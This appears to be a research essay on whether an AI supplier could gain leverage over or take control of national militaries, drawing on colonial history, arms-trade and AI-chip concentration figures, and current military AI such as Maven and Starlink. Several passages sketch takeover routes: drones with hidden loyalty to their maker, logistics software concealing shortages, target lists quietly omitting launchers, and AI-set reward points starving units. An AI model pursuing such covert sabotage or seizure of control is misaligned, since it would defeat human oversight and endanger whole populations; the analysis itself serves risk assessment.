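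*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation on Iraq and Pakistan, finds that clients may respond to a cut-off by giving in, bargaining, enduring the shortage or finding new suppliers. Their choice depends on whether they have another source and whether they think the supplier cares about their security. A client that still trusts an AI supplier might therefore tolerate warning signs for longer than is safe.

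A country's dependence on an arms supplier can outlast the government that chose the supplier. In *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, Mehrl (2025) expected new leaders to move away from their predecessors' arms suppliers but found no support for this. An opposition party that promised to get rid of a foreign AI system might find this much harder once in office.

Five hand-picked cases can only suggest which conditions matter. The conquests have a similar problem, because people remember them for succeeding. Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking, on the grounds that Afonso turned up only after Kokotajlo had predicted there would be more cases like Cortés and Pizarro. This slightly supports the argument, but the search was for another success. When asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved without finding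 much.

Others used very similar methods and failed. The French company in India lent troops to rival claimants, as the English company did, but lost. The Dutch East India Company backed a local princess against the king of Travancore in southern India. He defeated the company in a battle in 1741 and hired a captured Dutch officer to modernise his army. Afonso failed to take the port of Aden in 1513. The successes show that an outsider can gain control of several states with a small force of its own. To estimate how likely this is, we would need a list of all the attempts, including those that ended too early for anyone to write much about them.

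Research on military aid, by contrast, may understate how much control a supplier could have. The United States usually wanted cooperation from the governments it armed and seldom tried to rule them. Its failure to get its way on a particular policy is therefore weak evidence of what a supplier could do if it were willing to let a customer's army collapse.

### Which conditions an AI supplier could meet

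An AI supplier could easily meet the condition of continuing service, since its software needs updates. Customers would have fewer alternatives in a more concentrated market. Divided elites are common, and a company whose AI advised several ministers might learn which ones would cooperate against the others.

An AI company might not need an army to put its own forces in a country, the step that looks hardest. The East India Company's garrisons consisted mostly of Indian soldiers, and Indian rulers paid for them, but they followed the Company's orders. A drone fleet that a government bought but that secretly obeyed its manufacturer would be a modern version.

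The Nizam knew whose soldiers were camped near his capital, though, and this influenced him every day without a fight. A hidden loyalty would not influence a government this way, because a government cannot give in to a threat it does not know about. The loyalty would be useful only in a surprise attack, which would probably work only once because it would alert the other customers.

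## How concentrated the supply of weapons and of military AI is

Hyderabad lost control of its foreign policy once it could get troops from only one supplier. Few countries are in that position today, but many buy most of their imported weapons from a single state. The best public figures on these imports come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks deliveries of major arms such as aircraft, tanks, warships and missiles.

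### Who sells major arms

The United States accounted for 42% of the world's exports of major arms between 2021 and 2025, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). France came next with 9.8%, followed by Russia (6.8%), Germany (5.7%) and China (5.6%). These shares measure the volume of weapons, including gifts, rather than the money paid for them.

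An actor that controlled American exports alone would have some leverage over much of the world, because the United States delivered arms to 99 of the 162 states that imported them. But to control 70% of exports, it would need all five of these countries, including both the United States and its main rivals. Shares can also change quickly. Russia's was 21% in the previous five years, before its deliveries to Algeria, China and Egypt fell sharply.

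Individual countries often depend on one arms supplier much more than the world as a whole does. Japan got 95% of its imported arms from the United States, Taiwan 96% and Bahrain 99%. Belarus got almost all of its imports from Russia, and Pakistan got 80% from China. India has become less dependent on a single supplier. Russia's share of its arms imports fell from 70% in 2011–15 to 40%, and India now gets 29% from France and 15% from Israel. That change took about ten years, which is too slow to help in a crisis.

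Enemies rarely have the same main supplier. India and Pakistan, which fought briefly in May 2025, have no country in common among their top three suppliers. China supplied both Thailand and Cambodia, which also fought in 2025. It was Thailand's largest supplier, providing 49% of Thai arms imports, and Cambodia used Chinese rocket launchers. But Thailand flew Swedish and American aircraft armed with South Korean bombs, so China could not have grounded those aircraft.

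Ukraine's experience suggests that when a large supplier cuts back, others may not fully make up the difference. At least 36 states have armed Ukraine since 2022. When the United States reduced its military aid in 2025, European states, Australia and Canada sent large volumes, but total deliveries still fell well below those of 2023 and 2024. At least 25 states also agreed to buy American weapons for Ukraine, so part of the replacement still came from the United States.

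### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's percentage share and adds the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score. US regulators' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

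The concentration index for world arms exports, which is the sum of the exporters' squared percentage shares, is about 2,050. The United States contributes 1,764 (42²), France 96, Russia 46 and the other large exporters 144 between them. A market with five equal suppliers would score about the same. Regulators would worry about a merger in such a market, but a government whose main supplier refuses to sell still has several others to ask. The index has risen only slightly from about 1,920 in 2016–20, because the fall in Russia's share offset most of the effect of the rise in America's.

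Japan's imports score about 9,040 (95² + 3.4² + 0.9²), close to a monopoly. If American deliveries stopped, Japan's other foreign suppliers would have to send about twenty times as much as they do now to replace them.

A country's overall score may not show that it depends on one supplier for a particular weapon. At the end of 2025, buyers had ordered or preselected about 1,450 combat aircraft from the ten largest exporters, and 936 of these were American. The index is about 4,400 for these aircraft but only about 2,200 for tanks and similar vehicles, for which South Korea is the leading supplier. A government will therefore find it much easier to avoid buying American tanks than American combat aircraft.

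### What the trade figures leave out

SIPRI counts only weapons that pass from one country or armed group to another, so its figures leave out weapons that countries make for their own forces. China has dropped to 21st among importers, after its imports fell by 72% in five years while its own production grew. Russia received only 0.4% of world imports. When Israel and Iran attacked each other in 2025, Iran mostly used missiles it had made itself. To disarm these countries, an actor would have to control their factories, or the parts and software that go into their weapons, because controlling trade in finished weapons would not be enough.

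SIPRI's *Coverage* page also excludes small arms, ammunition, trucks, most components, repair services, technology transfers and surveillance drones lighter than 20 kg. Some of these are among a supplier's best sources of leverage. For example, twelve European states had 466 American F-35 combat aircraft on order or preselected at the end of 2025. SIPRI will count each aircraft once, when it arrives, but not the maintenance and software updates it needs for decades afterwards.

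The data can therefore overstate or understate a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Japan builds many of its own weapons, so its score of 9,040 makes it look more dependent than it is. A country that bought its jets twenty years ago and has imported nothing since may look independent, even though it could not keep them flying without the manufacturer.

### Weapons outside a central supplier's reach

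Most of the world's guns would keep working even if arms deliveries stopped. The Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* estimates that in 2017 civilians owned 857 million firearms, armies 133 million and police forces 23 million, for a total of over one billion. Rifles need no software updates and can last for decades, which is one reason insurgencies are hard to end.

Ammunition has to be replaced as it is used. It made up 35% of the value of reported small-arms imports between 2019 and 2024, more than any other category, according to the Small Arms Survey's *New Situation Update on the global authorized trade in small arms*. Reported exports grew from $5 billion to $9.2 billion a year over the same period. But cartridges are fairly simple to make, so a supplier that withheld them would probably gain less leverage than one that withheld air defence missiles.

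Some weapons also move in secret. In Sudan's civil war, George and colleagues could not identify who supplied the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the army, with four pieces of artillery and at least one air defence system. The Small Arms Survey describes trafficking networks as increasingly adaptive. Smuggling weakens any central supplier, because customers who are cut off can buy elsewhere. It could also help an AI system or a company arm a group without any government finding out.

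It is harder to say how concentrated the supply of cheap drones is. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine uses AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These run on Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of Nvidia's H200, a data centre chip. An army that runs such a model on the drone itself doesn't need a distant company's permission to fly it, and many workshops can assemble the drones from commercial parts.

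Drone parts come from fewer places than drones do. Ukraine's AI drones use Nvidia hardware, and China makes most of the world's small motors, batteries and magnets. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, which then had to limit customers to one battery per drone. Cutting off these parts would not disable existing drones, but armies lose drones so quickly that a cutoff could affect them within weeks.

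### AI chips and data centres

Nobody appears to publish comparable figures for military AI, partly because many of the contracts are secret. Stead and Hobbs cite three estimates for the chips and data centres that the most capable models need. Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity.

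Nvidia's share is smaller when measured by computing power instead of money. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the computing power that five leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google had about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei had the rest. The two measures probably differ partly because Nvidia's prices include its profit margin, whereas the *AI Chip Sales* database, from the research group Epoch AI, values Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers. Epoch AI says many of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

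Nvidia's 83% share by value contributes 83², or 6,889, to the index. The remaining 17% adds at most 17², or 289, so the total is between 6,900 and 7,200. Measured by computing power, the index is about 4,800.

| Market | Index | Equal suppliers that would give the same score |
|---|---|---|
| World exports of major arms, 2021–25 | 2,050 | 4.9 |
| Poland's arms imports, mostly from South Korea and the United States | 4,150 | 2.4 |
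| Combat aircraft on order or preselected | 4,400 | 2.3 |
| AI chips by computing power | 4,800 | 2.1 |
| Pakistan's arms imports | 6,500 | 1.5 |
| AI chips by value | 6,900–7,200 | 1.4 |
| Japan's arms imports | 9,040 | 1.1 |

On either measure, the world market for AI chips is much more concentrated than the world market for weapons. Nvidia's share of world AI chip sales by value is slightly larger than China's share of Pakistan's arms imports.

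Switching to another chip designer would not help much if TSMC stopped work, because TSMC also makes the custom chips that Nvidia's biggest customers are designing to rely less on Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*. The 90% figure may fall, because Intel and Samsung brought out chips of the latest generation before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*. TSMC also plans four more plants in Arizona (Fortune, 2026), which would help if a war cut off Taiwan, but the chips would still come from TSMC. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which Epoch AI says comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

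Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google probably owned a little over half, so the figure given for those three seems too high. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), although this excludes smuggled chips and computing power that they rent abroad.

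Companies that develop AI often own little of this hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together, including OpenAI, probably used less than half. The rest could run competing models, including for armies that had fallen out with their supplier.

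These shares also give different kinds of control. Nvidia can refuse to sell new chips, but those already sold keep working, so its leverage resembles a shell manufacturer's. A cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. If an army had no servers of its own, a cloud company with a quarter of the world's computing power might be more useful to an actor that wanted to disable the army quickly than a chip designer with 83% of sales.

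### What export controls check

Governments check legal arms sales. A manufacturer that wants to sell missiles abroad normally has to apply for an export licence, and officials consider who the buyer is and how it might use the missiles. The buyer usually signs a certificate promising not to pass the weapons on. Some exporting governments later send inspectors to check whether the buyer still has them. An AI system that brokered arms deals would therefore have to get approval from human officials in several ministries, or deceive them.

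Inspections are often incomplete, especially in a war. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion worth of sensitive weapons in Ukraine that needed extra monitoring. Nobody had confirmed on time where those weapons were, but that doesn't mean any had been stolen.

The main international agreement, the Arms Trade Treaty, took effect in December 2014. It bans transfers that a government knows would help someone commit genocide or certain other atrocities, and requires exporters to assess the risk of other serious abuses. Members must also keep a national list of items that need authorisation, according to UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute. But the United States, Israel and Turkey never ratified the treaty and Russia never signed it, so more than half of the world's exports of major arms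 come from countries outside it.

The Arms Trade Treaty's list of weapons combines seven categories from a 1991 UN register with small arms, and some groups already thought it too limited and out of date when states adopted it, according to Control Arms' *ATT Scope* (2026). Control Arms' *Parts and Components* (2026) calls the regulation of parts one of the most overlooked weaknesses in how states carry out the treaty, since parts can keep weapons working long after delivery. The treaty covers parts only if the buyer could assemble a listed weapon from them, which leaves out ordinary motors and computer chips. It does not list software. Members could change this, because Article 17(4) lets them review the treaty's scope in light of new technology (SIPRI, 2021).

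National rules often go further and cover software designed for weapons. General-purpose AI is harder to cover, because the same model can plan deliveries for a factory or an army. In January 2025 the US government announced a framework to control exports of trained models as well as chips, but within four months it said it would withdraw the framework. Gupta and Reddie add that controls based on computing power miss the small models that run on drones. They also argue that such controls push poorer countries to rent AI from abroad, which would make them more dependent on foreign suppliers.

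AI services may not involve an export in the usual sense. A foreign general who asks a model for advice over the internet receives only text, and the model never leaves its data centre. The US government can still intervene, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable, but that was an emergency order rather than a routine check before each sale.

A more basic limitation of all these controls is that they mainly protect the exporting country and third parties from the buyer. An official who approves a targeting system for export asks whether the buyer will misuse it, but leaves the buyer to find out whether the manufacturer secretly controls it.

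### Whether defence spending will spread the industry

In a paper on defence investment for Chatham House, a British think tank, Bego (2026) argues that the industry could become less concentrated as countries rearm, because governments that fear dependence on foreign AI are buying more from companies at home. Military contracts give these companies a large customer, attract investors and gather skilled people in one place, and some of what the companies develop later has civilian uses. Silicon Valley grew in much the same way on Cold War contracts. A fall in AI share prices might also help smaller countries, if investors moved from the most expensive models to cheaper open ones.

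Countries outside the United States seem to have begun building up their own supply of weapons and military AI. The European Union spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier, and by some estimates venture capital for European AI with both civilian and military uses grew by about 80% in a year. Germany's Helsing and Portugal's Tekever now compete with American companies in military AI. Israel ranks seventh on one index of AI strength, though it is 97th in population.

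Europe does not seem to be catching up with the United States, where defence technology still attracts about three times as much investment as in all of NATO's European members together. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. By a separate estimate, Europe's total grew by 80%, which suggests that America's grew faster, though the two estimates count different things. Large American technology companies also spent over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, about forty times what those start-ups raised.

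The figures on arms imports and computing show little sign that supply is becoming less concentrated. Arms imports by NATO's European members more than doubled between 2016–20 and 2021–25, but the American share stayed at 58%. The five largest owners of AI computing power increased their share from 63% to 71% in less than two years. SIPRI counts arms deliveries, though, and weapons can take years to arrive, so a decision in 2025 to buy European weapons would barely affect the import figures yet.

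Bego expects smaller countries to do better in the races to spread AI through the economy and find new uses for it than in the race to build the most advanced AI, which fits the evidence so far. There may soon be many more companies selling military AI, but most of them will probably still need chips from TSMC, and many will rent computing power from American companies. A country could then replace a bad targeting program fairly easily, but would have more trouble if its cloud provider cut it off.

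More national suppliers would also do little to prevent a coup. Suppose ten equally large countries each bought all their military AI from a different domestic company. The world market would score only 1,000 on the index, and no company could control several armies by itself. But each country's market would score 10,000, and whoever controlled its one supplier might be able to disable or take over its army.

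## AI in weapons supply, command and crises today

A company that dominates the market for AI chips or cloud services has power over an army only if the army relies on what it sells. Armies now use AI to write documents, track spare parts, find targets and guide drones. People still make the final decision in nearly all of these systems, though some spend only seconds on it. An army's dependence on a supplier becomes clearest when the supplier restricts its service, which has already happened in Ukraine.

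### Paperwork and supplies

The most widely used military AI does office work. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial AI models, had 1.7 million active users by August 2026, more than 42% of the department's people, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). These users had built 100,000 custom agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, and processed 11 million documents. Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026) also put adoption below 50% in June. Most of the agents probably summarise reports or fill in forms, which are much simpler tasks than running a supply chain for months with little direction (step 1).

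GenAI.mil offers models from several companies, so losing one would cause only minor disruption. Logistics software is harder to replace because it has to connect to an army's own records of parts, vehicles and suppliers. In August 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. A few months later the US Navy announced a $448 million programme that uses Palantir's software to manage shipbuilding and its suppliers.

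Officials still sign contracts and approve payments, but software that predicts shortages influences what they order first. A software supplier who wanted to weaken a navy could hide a coming shortage of valves until it delayed a submarine. The shipyard would notice when it ran out of valves and could then call the manufacturer, so this kind of sabotage would delay the navy by months but would not destroy its fleet.

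### Ukraine's points scheme

In Ukraine, success in battle helps determine which units get more weapons. Under a scheme the government launched in 2024, drone units upload videos of their attacks, and officials check the footage and award points for confirmed hits. The units spend these points on drones and other equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market. By autumn 2025, about 400 units were taking part.

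The scheme gets equipment to effective units quickly, without the usual requests up and down the chain of command. It also gives whoever sets the points a lot of influence over the fighting. In spring 2025 a unit earned 40 points for destroying a tank and 6 for killing a soldier, and the government later doubled the reward for killing a soldier to 12. If a tank was still worth 40 points, a unit that needed drones now had a reason to spend more time hunting infantry, although no commander had ordered it to.

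People fly the drones, check the videos and set the points in Ukraine's scheme, and no other country depends on it. The scheme would become dangerous if Ukraine, or a country that copied it, let an AI system check the videos and set the points. The system could deprive a brigade of equipment by rejecting its videos. The brigade could complain and show the footage to a human, but if the system made small changes to the points for different targets, the sabotage would be much harder to recognise.

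### Maven and the people who approve its targets

Maven, which the Pentagon has been developing since 2017, has three core functions, according to Defense One (2026). It generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage afterwards. For example, it might find a possible missile launcher in a satellite image, compare the location with intelligence databases, and suggest which aircraft and bomb to use. An officer then decides whether to attack.

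*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its most important targets in Iran. Steckler's Carnegie Endowment study reports that Maven's older image-recognition models had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, according to an official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war.

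That is about 340 targets a day. Spending an hour checking each one would take about 43 officers working eight-hour shifts. The military would need more people to cover the targets that officers checked and then rejected, and more on the first day, when AI helped to prioritize about 1,000 targets. The US military is large enough to staff this, so the volume of strikes would be a poor reason for checking targets hastily.

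Some checks clearly failed on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, when a strike on a primary school in Minab killed over 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. According to The Decoder, the military missed a note that one of its targets was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 it was hard to find people to do it. Better software may have hidden this shortage by letting fewer specialists produce more targets.

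In Gaza, the human role seems to have been smaller still. The Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli system called Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 people as possible militants. According to Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, operators said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked little more than that the target was male. At that speed, one analyst could check the whole list in about five working weeks. The Soufan Center (2026) also describes the checks as minimal, despite the system's substantial rate of false positives. The Israeli military has disputed this account and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts.

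A hurried reviewer is a weak safeguard against mistakes and an even weaker one against manipulation. If Maven's maker, or someone who had hacked the software, wanted to protect a missile launcher, they could make the software leave it off the list of proposed targets. An officer reviewing the list would not see the launcher, even after spending an hour on each target.

### The growth in drone strikes

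The Institute for Economics and Peace counted 364 drone strike events worldwide in 2018 and over 42,000 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity. Russia's war with Ukraine accounts for about four in five of the events since 2018, so the increase mostly reflects that war. The count also leaves out most drone flights. Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, so in five days it uses more drones than the number of strike events recorded worldwide in all of 2025.

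People pilot most of these drones. AI usually takes over only at the end, to keep the drone heading for the target the pilot chose even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Carnegie Endowment study cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army that lost this technology would need five times as many drones to reach the same number of targets.

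This is dependence on AI, but not on one supplier, because several companies make such systems. A Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, sells one for about $300 per drone. It is also hard for a maker to remotely switch off a guidance module that works without a radio link. A hidden flaw that stops drones from attacking certain vehicles, for example, would be a greater danger, though an army that launches thousands of drones a day would probably notice the pattern.

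A few drones do more on their own. Vision of Humanity says the Russian V2U can identify targets with no link to an operator once it is in the air. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned mission, circled together and then coordinated attacks on vehicles and civilians. Outside observers cannot easily tell whether the drones departed from their instructions or followed instructions that the observers did not know about. However, Steckler writes that every unmanned system in the war still needs at least one human pilot. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, because somebody has to prepare and launch a V2U even if nobody approves its targets.

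### How many countries share a supplier

Maven has spread further than any other AI targeting system whose customers are publicly known. Nine NATO members already used it when the alliance bought a version for its own military headquarters in 2025. Ukraine and Israel also use Palantir's software, and Britain announced a defence partnership with the company in September 2025.

| System | What people still decide | Who shares the supplier |
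|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Whether to use what the AI writes | The United States only, with models from several companies |
| Ukraine's points scheme | Which targets to attack, which hits count and what they are worth | Ukraine only |
| Maven | Whether to strike a proposed target | The United States, NATO headquarters and other NATO members |
| AI guidance for small drones | Usually the target | Many national makers, which often use the same foreign chips and parts |

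Countries that share a supplier may still run separate systems. If each country runs its own copy of Maven on its own servers, a hacker who breaks into one copy does not automatically gain access to the others. But Palantir writes the updates for every copy, so an insider there might be able to compromise them all.

None of Palantir's known military customers is an enemy of the United States. Russia and China use their own systems, and Vision of Humanity observes that leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. This makes it harder for a few companies to control military AI, but it also makes the technology available to armed groups.

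### Starlink near Kherson

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were advancing towards the Russian-occupied southern city of Kherson. They relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, to communicate, fly drones and aim artillery. According to a Reuters investigation published in July 2025, Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in parts of the region, and at least a hundred terminals lost service. Soldiers lost contact, drones stopped sending pictures, and an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav stalled.

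SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong, and Musk has said he would never cut Ukraine off. If the report is right, one person changed the course of an operation within hours, reportedly because he feared Russia might respond to a defeat with nuclear weapons. Ukraine still retook Beryslav and Kherson within two months.

Both sides in the war have also used Starlink. Russian units used smuggled terminals for years, until SpaceX and Ukraine began blocking unregistered terminals in February 2026 and many of those units lost their connection. No AI company is known to have had this kind of power over two opposing armies. SpaceX gained its power over the Russian units through a black market, without planning to, so an AI supplier might also acquire customers it never meant to serve.

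### The pause in American intelligence

In early March 2025, after an argument between President Trump and President Zelensky at the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Ukraine used this intelligence to find targets and get warning of missile attacks. The American satellite company Maxar also suspended Ukrainian access to images supplied through a US government programme. The pause lasted about a week and ended on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, which Russia did not accept in full.

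The timing suggests that a supplier of intelligence has more leverage than a supplier of shells, at least in the short term. An army can stockpile shells, but it needs new satellite images to track moving targets such as tanks. But Washington had also stopped weapons deliveries, so it is impossible to say how much the loss of intelligence contributed to Ukraine's decision.

Ukraine then became less dependent on the United States. France had continued to share intelligence during the pause, and in January 2026 President Macron claimed that it was providing two-thirds of the intelligence Ukraine received. Macron had an obvious reason to exaggerate France's role, but even a smaller share would show that a country can find a second source of intelligence within a year if it has wealthy allies willing to help. A supplier that uses its leverage openly may therefore lose some of it.

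### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Musk and the US government restricted services that Ukraine needed, whereas the Pentagon, a customer, cut off its supplier, Anthropic, after the company refused to change its terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog account of the court's opinion, describes how the dispute developed. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. The company refused on 26 February, keeping its two limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

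Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March. The war with Iran began between those dates, and Central Command used Claude to help choose targets on the first day of the war. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal memo hinted at uses in nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare.

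Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had good grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk. Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

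The 180-day period ended on 2 September, and the Pentagon may still have lacked an adequate replacement in late October. This is evidence that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. But the dispute is hardly evidence that the company was trying to take power, since it had tried to restrict particular uses of its AI rather than give orders to the armed forces.

It also shows why limits set by suppliers have both benefits and risks. A company that refuses to build fully autonomous weapons might prevent a president from getting an army of machines that never disobey, but the same ability to refuse could let a company decide which wars a government may fight. Employees may limit their companies as well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both faced criticism and resignations when they signed contracts without Anthropic's conditions, according to the Carnegie Endowment study.

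### The false report about a Chinese ship

Leaders can also depend on AI in a crisis even when no supplier wants to influence them. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) revealed that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

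American forces prepared to intercept and board a Chinese ship after an analyst used an AI chatbot to assess its cargo and the chatbot misidentified it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that officials called off the operation once they discovered this. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that they did so shortly before it was due to begin. One anonymous source told CNN that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

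People caught the error by rechecking the evidence before anyone acted on it. They had time because ships are slow. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles a day, whereas a ballistic missile can reach another continent in half an hour. Officials would have had much less time to find the mistake if the same chatbot had produced a false missile warning.

The incident is weak evidence that the military depends on AI for such decisions. An analyst chose to use a chatbot, and the officials who found the mistake did not need the chatbot to run or cancel the operation. But the error had spread well beyond the analyst by then, and commanders who read an official report may not know that a chatbot supplied its central claim. One source thought that boarding the ship would have led to war, but China might have only protested furiously.

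### Why the US military may change slowly

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil 54 days after ordering its launch, but a Carnegie Endowment study argues that AI will spread through the military much more slowly than military leaders hope, especially in autonomous drones. It cites the army's fitness test, which took twelve years to replace, and identifies eight barriers: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration and human oversight.

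Replicator, a programme that the Biden administration launched in 2023, ran into several of these obstacles at once. It was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while many of the drones used in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Switchblades had also struggled against Russian jamming. Officials told Steckler that the programme had to use the military branches' existing contracts, and that a committee of the branches chose the aircraft.

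Troops can also refuse to use what the Pentagon buys. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI software update because of doubts about relying on it in combat. Earlier, army helicopter units had deployed without their Shadow drones. Users therefore have an informal veto over new technology, including technology somebody has tampered with, but they lose that veto once they trust a system or have forgotten how to work without it.

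Poor communications also limit a company's control over weapons, because it cannot remotely steer a drone that has no link. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will take place where communications are bad or absent. But poor communications also give armies a reason to buy weapons that can act alone, and a hidden instruction inside such a weapon would not need a link.

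Steckler thinks a total war with an equal opponent would weaken most of these barriers. Ukraine has been in such a war since 2022 and still trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that even desperate armies find people more reliable than full autonomy for now. His study is more convincing about physical weapons than about software, since GenAI.mil and Maven both spread quickly.

The Pentagon is also reorganising around autonomous systems. In July 2026 Hegseth put one manager in charge of unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous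 Warfare Command*).

The new command was still a proposal on 30 November, when an internal memo set deadlines for the next steps (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The reorganisation might add little risk if separate service components keep their own software and authority to refuse orders. But if it leads all of them to buy one control system, it would create the kind of single point of failure that Torges warns about.

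### Rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It allows these weapons but requires their designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Steckler calls the directive loose by design, since it leaves open what counts as appropriate. The Pentagon was due to update it by September 2026.

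Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. Under the Pentagon's directive, a drone that keeps flying at a tank its pilot selected is semi-autonomous, while one that selects the tank itself is autonomous. A software update could be the only difference between them, and nobody could see it from the outside.

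No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on inhumane weapons, but the talks require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 states supported a General Assembly resolution that raised concerns about autonomy in weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against it and China abstained, according to Vision of Humanity. The resolution is not binding, and the states that did not support it include those with some of the most advanced military AI.

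Agreement has been easier to reach on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use them. The principle is useful, but neither side can easily verify whether the other follows it, or how much the people making those decisions rely on AI assessments of the situation.

These rules deal mainly with whether a human chooses the target. Directive 3000.09 also calls for cybersecurity and protection against tampering, which would make it harder for outsiders to take over a weapon. Neither the directive nor the UN resolution would stop several countries from depending on the same company. An alliance could comply with every rule on human judgement even if all its officers chose targets from lists generated by one supplier's software.

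### How far steps 2 to 4 have been met

Step 3, dependence in intelligence and crisis decisions, has gone furthest, although mostly in choosing targets rather than in deciding whether to fight. By the official's figures, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day without Claude, roughly three times as many as the United States struck on an average day in Iran, but fewer than 100 without the older image-recognition models. The Pentagon may therefore depend much more on Maven than on any one language model inside it. These figures measure only speed, however, and officers who had built their routines around Claude would probably work less well for a while without it.

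The evidence for step 2 is weaker. Ukraine's experience shows that losing a communications service or intelligence can make existing weapons much less effective within hours or days. But neither Starlink nor American intelligence sharing is mainly an AI system, and no army is known to have a decisive share of its weapons controlled by one company's AI. Armies could eventually become this dependent on logistics software, especially if they stop training people to do the work without it.

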